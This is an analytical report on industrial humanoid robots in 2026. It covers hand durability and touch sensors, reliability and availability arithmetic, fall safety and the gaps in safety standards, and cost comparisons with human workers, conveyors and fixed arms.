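Tesla confirmed much of this on its October earnings call. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that an Optimus engineer called the hand one of the hardest pieces of hardware and said its custom gears still raised reliability concerns. Elon Musk agreed that the hand was the main issue. Fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but still survive constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does. He also said Tesla had to make sure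 the robot didn't wear out after a month of use. He expects to solve these problems around the end of 2027, when Tesla plans to begin deliveries to other companies.

Tesla managers said on the call that most of the robot's electromechanical design, apart from the hand, is close to settled, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). This suggests the hand is a separate problem, not just one more sign of an immature product.

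### How robots feel

The cheapest common touch sensor is a thin film whose electrical resistance changes when squeezed. Fitting one costs 3,000 to 5,000 yuan, according to 谢 and 赵. It measures how hard an object presses but not which way it pulls, so it can easily miss the start of a slip.

A *magnetic* sensor has small magnets in a soft pad above a chip that measures magnetic fields. When an object presses or drags on the pad, the magnets move and the field changes in strength and direction, so the chip can distinguish a push from a sideways pull. Metal parts and nearby motors may disturb its readings.

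A *camera-based* sensor uses a camera to record its skin from the inside. The fingertip is a block of clear gel with a reflective coating, and small lamps light the coating from different sides. An object pressed into the gel leaves a dent, and the shading in the camera image shows the dent's shape. If the coating has dots on it, their movement shows how the object is dragging on the skin. Xing and colleagues used a sensor of this kind, called GelSight, and subtracted the first image from each later one so that the policy's input showed only what had changed.

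In *Touch2Insert* (2026), a robot used the same type of sensor to measure the outlines of a plug and its socket and work out how far apart they were. It inserted audio and Lightning plugs more than 95% of the time but did worse with USB-C, which fits more tightly.

A camera sensor records far more detail than the counts of sensing points in the table suggest. But it takes up space in the fingertip, and its gel is another soft part that wears. Magnetic and camera-based sensors are still mostly prototypes or small-batch products, and they often cost more than 10,000 yuan, which is more than the price of some entire hands.

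### Brooks's argument from touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks today's humanoids will not become dexterous however much their makers spend on training. He argues that the three great successes of machine learning, in speech, images and language, all relied on existing ways to capture the right data. Telephone companies had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, cameras had long recorded what the eye sees, and writing had recorded language. Nobody has developed an equivalent technology to record, store and play back touch.

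He then argues that human skill depends on touch. In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she dropped matches and took about four times as long, although she could see normally and still had feeling in the rest of her hand.

Yet companies such as Figure and Tesla were training their robots largely on video of people at work, which contains no touch data. Teleoperation, the other main source of data, provides little touch data either, because the operator rarely feels what the robot touches. Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He calls the idea that they will match human manual workers within decades "pure fantasy thinking". His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for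 investors' money, but his point about the data is easy to check. Zhang says that public datasets contain about a million recordings of whole robots at work but only tens of thousands of many-jointed hands doing fine work. A data-collection technician told 谢 and 赵 that data from one hand also doesn't transfer well to another.

The woman in the match experiment still lit the match after losing the feeling in her fingertips, though slowly and clumsily, so the experiment supports Brooks less than it first seems to. But she had a lifetime of practice, which a robot lacks.

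### Hooks, wrists and bigger knobs

Binder makes a similar point about people who have lost a hand. Many have farmed and welded with a split hook, two rigid fingers opened and closed by a cable. The hook has no sense of touch and is cruder than today's robot hands, so Binder concludes that a good enough mind can manage with poor hands. But the wearer feels the cable's tension through the shoulder harness and often has a healthy second hand. Binder also cites remote manipulators, but the early ones linked the operator's handles to the tongs mechanically, so the operator also felt some of the force.

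A robot can get that sort of feedback from its wrist. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, compares this approach to self-driving cars, which use radar and laser scanners to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes. The connector experiments support her comparison. Xing and colleagues got most of their improvement from the force sensor, before they added touch sensors to the fingers. Shan and colleagues also used a second arm with no touch sensors, and it succeeded in all 50 attempts at five tasks, including inserting a plug and peeling vegetables. However, they had to fix the peeler in the gripper with extra supports to stop it slipping, which a person's hand would not have needed.

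The Astra result also challenges Brooks's argument because the model had no training on touch data for these tasks. It received the forces as numbers and reasoned about them using a page of advice. This is nothing like human dexterity, but plugging in a cable doesn't seem to require that. The same approach probably wouldn't work for handling a match or cloth, which Aitu's Lou Lingtong compares to tofu in People's Daily.

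The last reply is to change the work to suit robots. Binder expects factories to mount tools directly on robot arms, since a screwdriver needs a handle only if a hand has to hold it. Timothy B. Lee suggests that machines might get bigger knobs. Server makers could change their designs considerably, and some racks already have power connectors that join automatically when someone slides the server in. Such changes don't help with equipment already in place, or with the many small suppliers that have no reason to redesign anything for robots.

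### Is the body or the control the tighter limit?

Ajeya Cotra leans towards control as the main obstacle. She asks whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million, and whether what stands in the way is a lack of knowledge or only a lack of profit. Lee doubts that current hands come close to human ones, but he stresses durability and repair even more. Even a very intelligent robot is useless to most businesses if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out motor.

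For a single attempt at a task, the evidence favours Cotra's view. In simulation, Shan and colleagues' system succeeded in 96.7% of attempts at six tasks, while robot models trained on demonstrations of those tasks reached at most 68.3%. The improvement required better control and use of force measurements, but no new hand. The result also suggests that general AI models may take over more of the detailed control of robots than Amazon's tests of visual skills implied. Makers can already build hands with 42 degrees of freedom, but Zhang says the industry has no mature way to do useful work with even 20 or 30 of those degrees of freedom.

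For a month of work, Lee has the better case, at least for jobs that need fingers. A million robots whose hands lasted six weeks would need about 17 million new hands a year. Analysts cited by National Business Daily expect China to sell about 70,000 in 2026. Better AI can't stop a cord from fraying, though it could make a robot grip more gently and help engineers design a tougher hand.

The two disagree less than it appears, because Lee also thinks that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the machines around them. Such robots would use simple grippers, which are already durable, so control would again be the main limit. Jobs that nobody redesigns would still require fingers, and whether short-lived fingers are acceptable depends largely on who repairs them. A working life of a few weeks might be tolerable if one robot could replace another's tendons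 in three minutes, but threading a cord through a robot's finger is the sort of job that is still hard for robots.

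## How reliable and safe must a robot be to work a shift?

A robot that moves one bin a minute and succeeds 99% of the time fails about five times in an eight-hour shift. That may be good enough for stocking a shelf, but a production line with many robots in a row needs a success rate closer to 99.9%. Humanoid makers have published rates from 90% to 99.99%, usually without saying how often a person had to help. Most humanoids still work apart from people, partly because a two-legged robot can fall on someone and nobody has finished an international safety standard for such robots.

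### One robot, one shift

The *success rate per cycle* is the share of attempts that the robot completes correctly, and *interventions per hour* is how often a person has to step in. The *mean time between failures* (MTBF) is the average working time from one stoppage to the next. The *mean time to repair* (MTTR) is the average time until the robot is running again, including the wait for someone to arrive. Together, these two times give the *availability*, the share of scheduled time in which the robot is able to work:

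availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Suppose a robot makes 60 moves an hour, or 480 in eight hours of work, and each failed move stops it until a person spends four minutes fixing the problem.

| Success per move | Failures in 480 moves | Person's time | MTBF | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 192 minutes | 10 minutes | 71% |
| 99% | 4.8 | 19 minutes | 100 minutes | 96% |
| 99.9% | 0.48 | 2 minutes | Nearly 17 hours | 99.6% |

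If the robot succeeds at 90% of its moves, a person spends 40% of a shift on repairs. The robot stops during each repair, so it would need more than eleven hours, rather than eight, to complete 480 moves.

Robots can recover from some failures without a person's help. Siemens' *The Rise of Embodied AI* (2026) reports that the HMND 01 at Erlangen, which worked at exactly this pace, succeeded more than 90% of the time and ran for over 30 minutes without help. If it had succeeded only 90% of the time, the chance of 30 good moves in a row would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. So the robot either did much better than 90% or noticed many of its failures and tried again. If a second try is as likely to work as the first, a robot with a 90% success rate succeeds within two tries 99% of the time. But some failures can't be fixed by retrying, such as tipping a bin of screws onto the floor.

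A robot that rarely fails but takes long to repair can lose as much working time as one that fails often but recovers quickly. Suppose a robot breaks a joint once every 500 working hours and then waits 20 hours for a technician and a spare part. It is available 96% of the time, the same as a robot that drops a bin every 100 minutes and waits four minutes for help.

### Twenty stations in a row

On a line where each station feeds the next directly, one stopped station soon stops the rest. If the stations fail independently, the share of time that all of them work is the product of their availabilities. For 20 stations that are each available 99% of the time, that is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

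Factories limit the effect of stoppages with buffers, small stocks of parts between stations. If the line handles one part a minute and repairs take four minutes, a buffer of five parts lets the next station work through a typical stoppage. Such a buffer is easy to keep for tablets but much harder for car bodies.

For all 20 stations to run at once 95% of the time without buffers, each must be available about 99.74% of the time. If repairs take four minutes, each station can stop only once in 26 working hours. At 60 moves an hour, that means about 99.94% of moves must succeed. A robot that fills a shelf well ahead of time can fail far more often before it delays anyone.

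Li Long manages the robotics business at Longcheer, the tablet manufacturer that uses AgiBot's robots. He said a single malfunction can disrupt an entire line, and he called matching human pace with very high reliability "the key problem we still need to solve" (Zhang, 2026, *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*).

### What the makers publish

Car makers rarely publish the availability of their lines, so Figure's targets for its robot at BMW, a success rate above 99% and no interventions, are the best public guide to what they need. The robot averaged about 240 cycles a day, so a 99% success rate would still leave two or three bad loads each day. To meet both targets, the robot would have to correct most of those itself.

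Makers of conventional industrial arms commonly advertise a mean time between failures of tens of thousands of hours. That figure covers breakdowns of the arm itself, not stoppages because a part arrived crooked, so it isn't directly comparable with a success rate.

In March 2026 a humanoid made by Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, loaded self-tapping nuts in the company's car factory for three hours, succeeding 90.2% of the time at 76 seconds a cycle, according to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026). That is about 140 cycles and 14 failures, if it worked without a break. By July its success rate on this job was 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers, TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports. Two newer jobs, sorting side panels for the centre console and folding parts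 bins, had success rates of 90%. Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that Xiaomi left out the cycle time, the uptime, the degree of autonomy and the number of parts handled. The robot may have improved partly by slowing down.

Xiaomi's figures imply that its workers also get about one in 100 wrong. But a worker who drops a nut picks up another, whereas a robot may stand still until someone comes.

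Robots can improve quickly at a fixed task. Humanoid, which makes the HMND 01, reports in *KinetIQ Ascend* that a few days of learning raised the robot's success rate at lifting a tote with two arms from 78% to 99% and more than doubled its pace.

| Robot and task | Published success rate | Failures in 480 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, loading nuts, March 2026 | 90.2% | 47 |
| Xiaomi, loading nuts, July 2026 | 98% | About 10 |
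| Xiaomi's human workers, loading nuts | About 99% | About 5 |
| Xiaomi, side panels and parts bins | 90% | 48 |
| HMND 01, moving totes at Siemens | Above 90% | Fewer than 48 |
| Humanoid, lifting totes after practice | 99% | About 5 |
| AgiBot G2, handling tablets, April 2026 | Over 99% or over 99.9% | Fewer than 5, or fewer than 0.5 |
| AgiBot G2, handling tablets, June 2026 | 99.99% | 0.05 |
| Figure 02, loading sheet metal | Target only, above 99% | Not known |
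| Agility's Digit, moving totes | None | Not known |

Agility reports operating hours and totes moved, which aren't enough to calculate a failure rate. Figure reports hours and parts handled, and it names the robot component that failed most but not how often it failed. Xiaomi, Humanoid and AgiBot publish success rates, but none of the five companies gives a mean time between failures (MTBF) or a count of interventions alongside its results.

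### Where the 99.9% claim comes from

IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that AgiBot's G2 worked for 140 continuous hours on a Longcheer production line with a 99.9% success rate. The G2 is a wheeled humanoid, according to its user manual (AgiBot, 2026).

The figure comes from a press release that AgiBot (2026) issued on 15 April. The robots had to pick up tablets, place them in a test fixture and sort the good ones from the defective ones. The release gives a success rate of "over 99.9%" but no number of attempts. It describes the 140 hours as cumulative, so they may not have been a single run. It puts downtime below 4%, which means availability of at least 96%. That would be low for a station on a long line, because twenty stations at 96% would all be running at once only 44% of the time.

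AgiBot (2026) had posted almost the same text on its own website a day earlier, but with a success rate of "over 99%". The difference is between one failure in 100 and one in 1,000. The Financial Daily gives a third figure for the same project, above 99.5%.

CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports that the robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. This is probably the run that People's Daily attributes to a company called PIABOT, since the model name, the length and the hourly rate all match. A robot with a true success rate of 99.9% would complete that many tasks without an error about 10% of the time, and one with a rate of 99.8% only about 1%. The run is good evidence for a rate above 99.8%, but it is too short to establish 99.9%. AgiBot could also choose which eight hours to publicise.

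The six-day trial in June was more convincing, because AgiBot broadcast it live from a customer's line. AgiBot (2026) reports 64,828 tasks in more than 64 hours with a success rate of 99.99%, which implies six or seven failed tasks. The line produced 17,625 tablets in that time, so the robots performed almost four tasks per tablet. If each failure affected a different tablet, the success rate per tablet was about 99.96%.

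In one failure Zhang describes, a robot lost its connection to the test equipment, two tablets ended up stacked, and someone had to step in. The robot moved to another station and was working again about two minutes later. Zhang also gives the working hours as 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., which fits a total of 64 hours. The Shanghai Municipal Government, however, described the trial as running around the clock.

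This is the best public evidence so far that a humanoid can be reliable enough for a production line. But the robots did a narrow job with flat, rigid objects, and they had been at the factory since December. AgiBot's and Longcheer's engineers had fixed about 60 problems in that time, including faulty sensor readings that made robots collide.

### Batteries, heat and worn joints

Even a robot that never fails has to recharge. Most humanoids run for two to four hours, and McKinsey says they could cover a full shift by swapping batteries or charging quickly during breaks. Agility chose fast charging for its new robot, Digit 5. Its battery lasts 90 minutes and charges in nine minutes, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The robot can work at most 91% of the time, so a site that needs ten robots working at all times would have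 to buy eleven.

To charge in a tenth of its working time, a robot must take in energy ten times as fast as it uses it, which heats the battery. A robot on one shift would charge about five times a day, or more than 1,200 times a year. Lithium-ion cells typically last several hundred to a few thousand full charges, so the battery may need replacing every year or two.

The G2 has two batteries that a person can swap while the robot is running, and it can work while charging, according to Humanoid Guide's *AGIBOT scales semi-humanoid robots in electronics lines*. This suits a robot that stays near one station. AgiBot claims a ten-hour battery life for its A3 model, CnTechPost reports. That would cover a shift if the robot can do heavy work for that long. But storing more energy raises the risk of overheating, and safer battery chemistries hold less energy, according to McKinsey.

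Motors heat up too. A motor's turning force is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. Even holding a bin in place produces heat. Digit 5 can carry 50 pounds, compared with 35 for the previous model. With the same motors and gears, the heat from the load alone would roughly double, since (50/35)² is about 2. A robot that overheats has to slow down or rest, and this tends to happen late in a shift.

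Figure blames heat and tightly packed parts for the trouble with its robot's forearm at BMW. In the next model, its engineers removed a circuit board and the cables that bent as the wrist moved.

Each powered joint also has a *reducer*, precision gearing that lowers the motor's speed to increase its turning force, and its teeth and bearings wear. Figure's robot took an estimated 1.2 million steps in 1,250 hours, and every step sends a small shock through the leg joints. Failure rates add up across joints, so a robot with more joints breaks down more often. If each joint runs for 10,000 hours on average before it fails, a humanoid with 28 joints will have a failure about every 357 hours, or every nine weeks on a single shift. A six-jointed arm with equally good joints will have one about every 1,667 hours. The estimate for the humanoid excludes its hands, which wear out sooner.

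### Why a walking robot can't simply switch off

The usual way to make a dangerous machine safe is to cut its power. An industrial arm then applies its brakes and holds its position, and a wheeled robot rolls to a halt. But a legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls without power.

AgiBot's *灵犀X2 旗舰版用户使用指南*, the user guide for the small X2 humanoid often seen at shows, warns that pressing the emergency stop releases every joint and the robot collapses. It tells users to keep the robot in a protective frame and to use the stop only in an emergency. A larger robot is more dangerous when it falls, and it might be carrying a bin of metal parts. If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall topples like a post, its head hits the ground at about 7 metres a second, or 25 km/h.

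A legged robot therefore needs time to stop safely, and a nearby person can cover a lot of ground in that time. Where a machine slows and stops as people approach, engineers calculate a minimum distance. In simplified form it is:

*D* = *v*ₚ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *b*

Here *v*ₚ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *t*ᵣ its reaction time, *t*ₛ the time it takes to stop and *b* the distance it travels while stopping. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the robot moves at 1. A wheeled robot that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.4 needs about 1.1 metres of separation. A legged robot that takes 1.5 seconds to steady itself and sit down needs about 3.4 metres, plus another 1.7 if it might fall over, and aisles are often narrower than that.

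Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, and Agility is trying to remove that need with Digit 5. The robot has sensors to detect people, is meant to stop or sit down before it hits anyone, and gives light and sound signals before it moves. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says in a Bloomberg report reprinted by Claims Journal that a warehouse can't put plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20 around each of 150 robots. If he meant feet, the enclosures alone would take up about 2,800 square metres. MoveTheNeedle.news reported in November that Digit 5 was still in development.

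### Standards for arms and for robots that balance

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which has two parts. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot itself, including its emergency stops, speed limits, stopping distances and cybersecurity. Part 2 covers the finished installation, with its tools, guards and layout. Both apply to workplaces that exclude the public.

The standard allows people to share a space with a robot if a worker guides it by hand, if it slows or stops as people come near, or if it moves gently enough that a collision does no harm. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application, and an arm that moves gently is still dangerous if it is holding a knife.

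None of these standards was written for a robot that walks. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that must balance to stay upright, and a standard for service robots doesn't apply in industry. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still.

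ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap by covering industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". By June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early version on which national standards bodies comment. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would put publication in mid-2028. A second part, on installing such robots at a site, will follow.

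The draft does not cover use underground, in corrosive or explosive surroundings, or with loads such as molten metal and acids, so the mines, smelters and some of the chemical plants in the AI hardware supply chain will need other rules. It also excludes robots whose travel is entirely under an operator's control, which include some teleoperated humanoids.

China may move faster. In August its industry ministry proposed at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Xinhua reports that on 2 December the ministry announced a week-long consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety. These are still plans to write standards, and the one Xinhua describes in detail covers ethical issues such as privacy and emotional dependence on robots.

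Some makers don't intend to wait for ISO's standard. According to *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), humanoids could be working without fences within 18 months, by about April 2028, shortly before the standard is due. A company can use a robot without such a standard, but must then judge the risk itself. *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* notes that the lack of rules is among the most frequently mentioned barriers to wider use, and that companies using two-legged robots now bear the risk of injury and damage from falls. For most of these companies, a fence is the simplest way to manage that risk.

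### Injuries so far

Most reported accidents with humanoids happened at public shows. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) describes one that injured an elderly spectator in a collision in Chengdu and another, made by XPeng, that fell over on stage in Shenzhen. Few humanoids have worked close to factory staff, so the low number of workplace injuries is weak evidence that they are safe.

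Industrial arms have a much longer history, and the fences around them have not prevented every death. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 2018 American case in which a 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the machines so he could check the repair. He watched two cycles without trouble. When he stepped closer during the third, one of the arms struck his head.

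When a robot behind a fence fails, someone may have to go inside. A humanoid that fails 48 times a shift could bring a person within its reach 48 times, so making it more reliable also makes it safer.

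## When is a humanoid cheaper than a worker or a simpler machine?

A $100,000 humanoid that works two shifts a day at half a person's speed costs about $30 for each hour of human work it replaces, close to what an American warehouse worker costs an employer. Makers quote much lower rates, mostly because they assume full human speed and very long working days. If a job will stay the same for years, a conveyor or a fixed arm is usually cheaper than either the humanoid or the worker.

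### The cost of an hour's work

A buyer needs to know what it costs to get the work that a person would do in an hour:

cost per human-equivalent hour = (purchase price / lifetime hours + maintenance + supervision + energy) / productivity

Maintenance, supervision and energy are costs per hour of robot operation. Productivity is the robot's hourly output divided by a person's.

Suppose a $100,000 robot works 16 hours a day, 250 days a year, for three years. That is 12,000 hours, so the purchase price comes to $8.33 an hour. Maintenance at $15,000 a year adds $3.75, and one $30-an-hour supervisor for every ten robots adds $3. Ignoring electricity, which costs little, the total is about $15 per robot hour. If the robot works at half human speed, it costs about $30 to do what a person does in an hour.

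The table shows how that $30 changes when one assumption at a time becomes twice as bad or twice as good.

| Assumption | In the example | Twice as bad | Twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity relative to a person | 50% | $60 | $15 |
| Working hours over three years | 12,000 | $54 | $18 |
| Purchase price | $100,000 | $47 | $22 |
| Maintenance per year | $15,000 | $38 | $26 |
| Robots per supervisor | 10 | $36 | $27 |

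Productivity matters most because it divides every other cost. Working hours come next, since the owner pays for the robot whether it is working or not. The robot's price matters less than one might expect, because even a free robot would cost $13.50 per human-equivalent hour here.

The supervision cost is low only because the example assumes a fairly reliable robot. At 60 moves an hour and four minutes of help per failure, one person can look after about 12 robots that succeed 98% of the time. If they succeed only 90% of the time, one person can manage just two or three, and the total rises from $30 to $48. Maintenance could also cost much more. Replacement parts for one working Optimus reportedly cost nearly $100,000 a year, which would bring the total to about $73.

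### Prices and rents in 2026

Most of the Chinese prices below come from China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026). The Walker S2 price comes from Humanoid.Guide's *Walker S2*, a page labeled "Not Verified". Digit's prices come from Agility's stock market filing, as reported in Crowe's *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (2026).

| Robot | Price | Type |
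|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 | From about $4,000 | Small entry-level model |
| Unitree G1 | About $13,500 to $16,000 | Child-sized, mostly for research |
| Astribot T1 | From 89,900 yuan (about $13,000) | Industrial |
| Leju Kuavo | 308,100 yuan (about $45,000), average for 2025 | Full-sized |
| UBTECH Walker S2 | $80,000 | Industrial |
| Agility Digit 5 | $200,000, or $8,500 a month | Warehouse and factory |

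The Chinese maker EngineAI puts the cost of a humanoid that can do practical tasks at under 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000, according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026). Astribot's price makes that believable, but a low price means little without a figure for how much work the robot does. In late 2025, UBTECH announced Walker S2 orders worth more than 800 million yuan, which would be about 1,400 robots at $80,000 each.

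A customer who rents Digit pays $25,000 for deployment on top of the rent, which covers software and maintenance. A buyer pays $20,000 for deployment and then about $36,000 a year. Few customers have paid these rates so far. Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 would cover the rent on only three or four robots. According to *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), written by a venture investor, the filing discloses only one actual sale price, $210,000 each for five robots sold to an investor in Agility.

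The customer behind the $300 million order will probably pay less than the list rate. 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026) reports that Agility will give this customer 453 warrants (rights to buy shares) for every robot it orders.

### What the hourly rates assume

Agility told the Wall Street Journal that Digit costs $10 to $25 an hour, while an entry-level job at the Schaeffler plant pays $20, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*. That range was for an earlier Digit, and the new rent of $8,500 a month makes it hard to match. A customer would have to run the robot 340 hours a month, or about two eight-hour shifts each workday, to bring the cost down to $25 an hour. Reaching $10 is impossible, because it would take 850 hours and a month has only about 730. On the two four-hour shifts that Digit worked at Schaeffler, the rent comes to about $50 an hour.

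A $20 wage also understates what a worker costs. Sankar adds payroll tax and benefits, or a staffing agency's markup, to the median American wage for this kind of work and gets $24 to $28 an hour. At that labour cost, Digit breaks even at roughly 330 hours a month. Agility's finance chief used a labour cost of $30.50 an hour at an investor day in October. 钛媒体 calculates that Digit would cost less than half that, $14 an hour, if it worked 20 hours a day all year.

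These comparisons assume that Digit does as much work in an hour as a person. If Digit works at half a person's speed, then at Sankar's break-even rent of about $26 an hour, the work a person does in an hour would cost about $52.

Agility also assumes Digit will last five years. Sankar points out that the company wrote off $2.8 million in 2025, most likely on older robots it retired early. Excluding supervision, a purchased Digit that works two shifts costs $20 an hour if it lasts five years, but $27 if it lasts three.

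### How much work a humanoid gets done

UBTECH's brand manager said its Walker robots were 30% to 50% as productive as people, and only in certain tasks, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). UBTECH wants to reach 80% by 2027, Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. In the $100,000 example, a human-equivalent hour costs $50 at 30% productivity and $19 at 80%, so reaching the target would make the robot clearly cheaper than a worker who costs $30 an hour.

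A humanoid can evidently keep up with a person on a well-chosen task. Apollo, the American company Apptronik's humanoid, reached 96% of the human baseline in warehouse tests such as kitting (gathering the items for one order or product), according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). The article doesn't mention who measured this or how often a person had to help. PIABOT's robot beat a worker at tapping screw threads, at least in its fastest cycle. Neither result shows that a humanoid can keep up for months.

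钛媒体 is much more pessimistic and estimates that Digit costs two to seven times as much as a person for the same work. The estimate assumes that Digit does between a fifth and a fifteenth as much work per hour as a person. Those fractions are guesses prompted by the small number of totes Digit had moved at GXO's Georgia warehouse. But that total also depends on how many totes arrived and how long the robots were switched on, so it's a poor guide to their speed.

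GXO has tried several makers' robots, so its own judgement is more useful. Its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, told analysts in August that the company had run 45 humanoid pilots, according to FreightWaves' *North America becomes GXO's fastest-growing market in Q2, topping $782M*. "We have not achieved ROI [return on investment] on humanoids yet," he said, and he thought it was a couple of years away.

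GXO nevertheless agreed in November to a plan to rent up to 1,000 Apollos over four years. 钛媒体 had already suggested, after GXO expanded its use of Digit, that the company was paying to learn how to use such robots before they become cheap. The terms limit GXO's risk, because the rollout goes ahead only if trials starting in 2027 meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). Agility's large order has similar conditions, and another batch of robots is released each time Digit masters a new task.

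### Binder's six weeks

Binder gives a far more optimistic example. If a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

For that to hold, the robot must match a person's pace, never stop to charge, and need no repairs, supervision or set-up. The computing that controls it must cost almost nothing. The owner must also have work for it at all hours, including nights and weekends, that someone would otherwise be paid to do. Binder is describing a future in which AI can do any job a person can, so it is reasonable for him to assume full speed without supervision, but that would be a poor assumption for a robot bought in 2026.

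A fuller version of the calculation is:

payback time in hours = purchase price / (wage × productivity − running cost per hour)

If the robot works at half speed and needs maintenance and supervision, as in the earlier example, it saves $15 of labour an hour and costs $6.75 an hour to run. A $30,000 robot then pays for itself in about 3,600 hours, or 11 months on two shifts. That is much longer than six weeks, but the robot would still be an excellent investment. A $100,000 robot takes three years to pay for itself, which is its whole working life.

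Binder's case can still hold despite considerable practical difficulties if the robot is cheap enough. He argues that a humanoid uses much the same kinds of parts as a car and should cost tens of thousands of dollars at car-industry volumes. The G1 already costs less than that, but it is the size of a child. It is harder to make a robot at that price that can do an adult's job for three years.

Agility's claims depend on similar assumptions. According to Paradi Lab, an investment blog, Agility claims that a purchased Digit pays for itself in about 1.1 years. With Agility's own prices and labour at $30.50 an hour, the robot would have to work about 21 hours a day, every day, at full human speed to do that. On two shifts, five days a week, payback takes about two and a half years. At half speed on the same schedule, it takes nearly nine years, much longer than the robot's expected life of five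 years.

### Steady work and changing work

A conveyor is usually the best choice for carrying identical bins along the same route for ten years. It runs all day, needs no training and, unlike a humanoid, has no hands that wear out. But it can't lift a bin off a shelf, and someone has to rebuild the conveyor if the factory moves the machine at its far end.

A fixed arm can do the lifting, but the engineering around it may cost more than the arm itself. Suppose the arm costs $50,000 and set-up for each new job costs another $100,000. Suppose also that a humanoid costs $100,000 and set-up for each new job costs $25,000, the same as Digit's deployment fee. If a humanoid works at half the arm's speed, the factory needs two of them to keep up with the arm.

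| Number of different jobs | One fixed arm | Two humanoids at half speed | One humanoid at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150,000 | $250,000 | $125,000 |
| 3 | $350,000 | $350,000 | $175,000 |
| 6 | $650,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |

These round numbers are illustrative and leave out maintenance, which would count against the humanoids. If the robots last three years, the slow humanoids break even when the job changes every year. A humanoid as fast as a person would be cheaper than the arm even on a single job, though an arm that lasts ten years would eventually be cheaper.

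An arm on wheels is as easy to move to a new job as a humanoid and has fewer joints to buy and repair, so it should be cheaper wherever the floor is flat. The blog Live in the Future compared the cost of moving a tote and found that the humanoid Digit could start to compete with workers as wages rise, but never with a specialised warehouse robot from Brightpick. The blog argues that the reason to buy a humanoid is that it can walk to another station and do something else.

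That would also raise its working hours, which matter almost as much as its speed. 钛媒体 describes a humanoid that could move totes in the morning, unload pallets in the afternoon and check products at night. The outlet estimates that Digit robots now work 720 to 2,400 hours a year, compared with the 4,000 assumed in the example above, but it had to guess how many robots each site has.

A humanoid has less to offer in a building where simpler machines already move most of the goods. Amazon has tested Agility's Digit for years in warehouses it designed around other robots. 钛媒体 reports that by June 2026 Agility no longer listed Amazon as an active commercial customer, although it hopes to resume work with Amazon once Digit 5 is out.

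### The last 10% of the job

Lee's argument that a simpler machine can do 90% of a task, with a person doing the rest, looks strong in these terms. If the $150,000 arm works two shifts a day for ten years and needs $5,000 of maintenance a year, it costs $5 an hour. Adding a tenth of the time of a worker who costs $30 an hour brings the total to $8. The $100,000 humanoid costs $30 for the same work at half speed and $15 at full speed.

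But this assumes that one person can serve ten arms. At a small site with a single arm, the worker may have nothing else to do, and the combination costs $35 an hour. Lee's pairing therefore works best in large factories and worst at scattered sites such as remote mines. At such sites, a robot that could do the worker's share of the job would save an entire wage.

### Could one mass-produced design become cheaper?

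The main reply to Lee is that engineers have to design each special-purpose installation separately, whereas a humanoid's maker can spread the cost of one design over a million robots. Agility expects the parts for a Digit to cost $150,000 at launch, $75,000 when it builds 1,000 a year and $30,000 at 10,000 a year. Between 1,000 and 10,000 a year, the cost falls by about 24% each time output doubles. Agility made this forecast while trying to attract investors, and the latest change in cost was an increase, from about $125,000 for the previous Digit, because the new model has extra sensors and safety computers.

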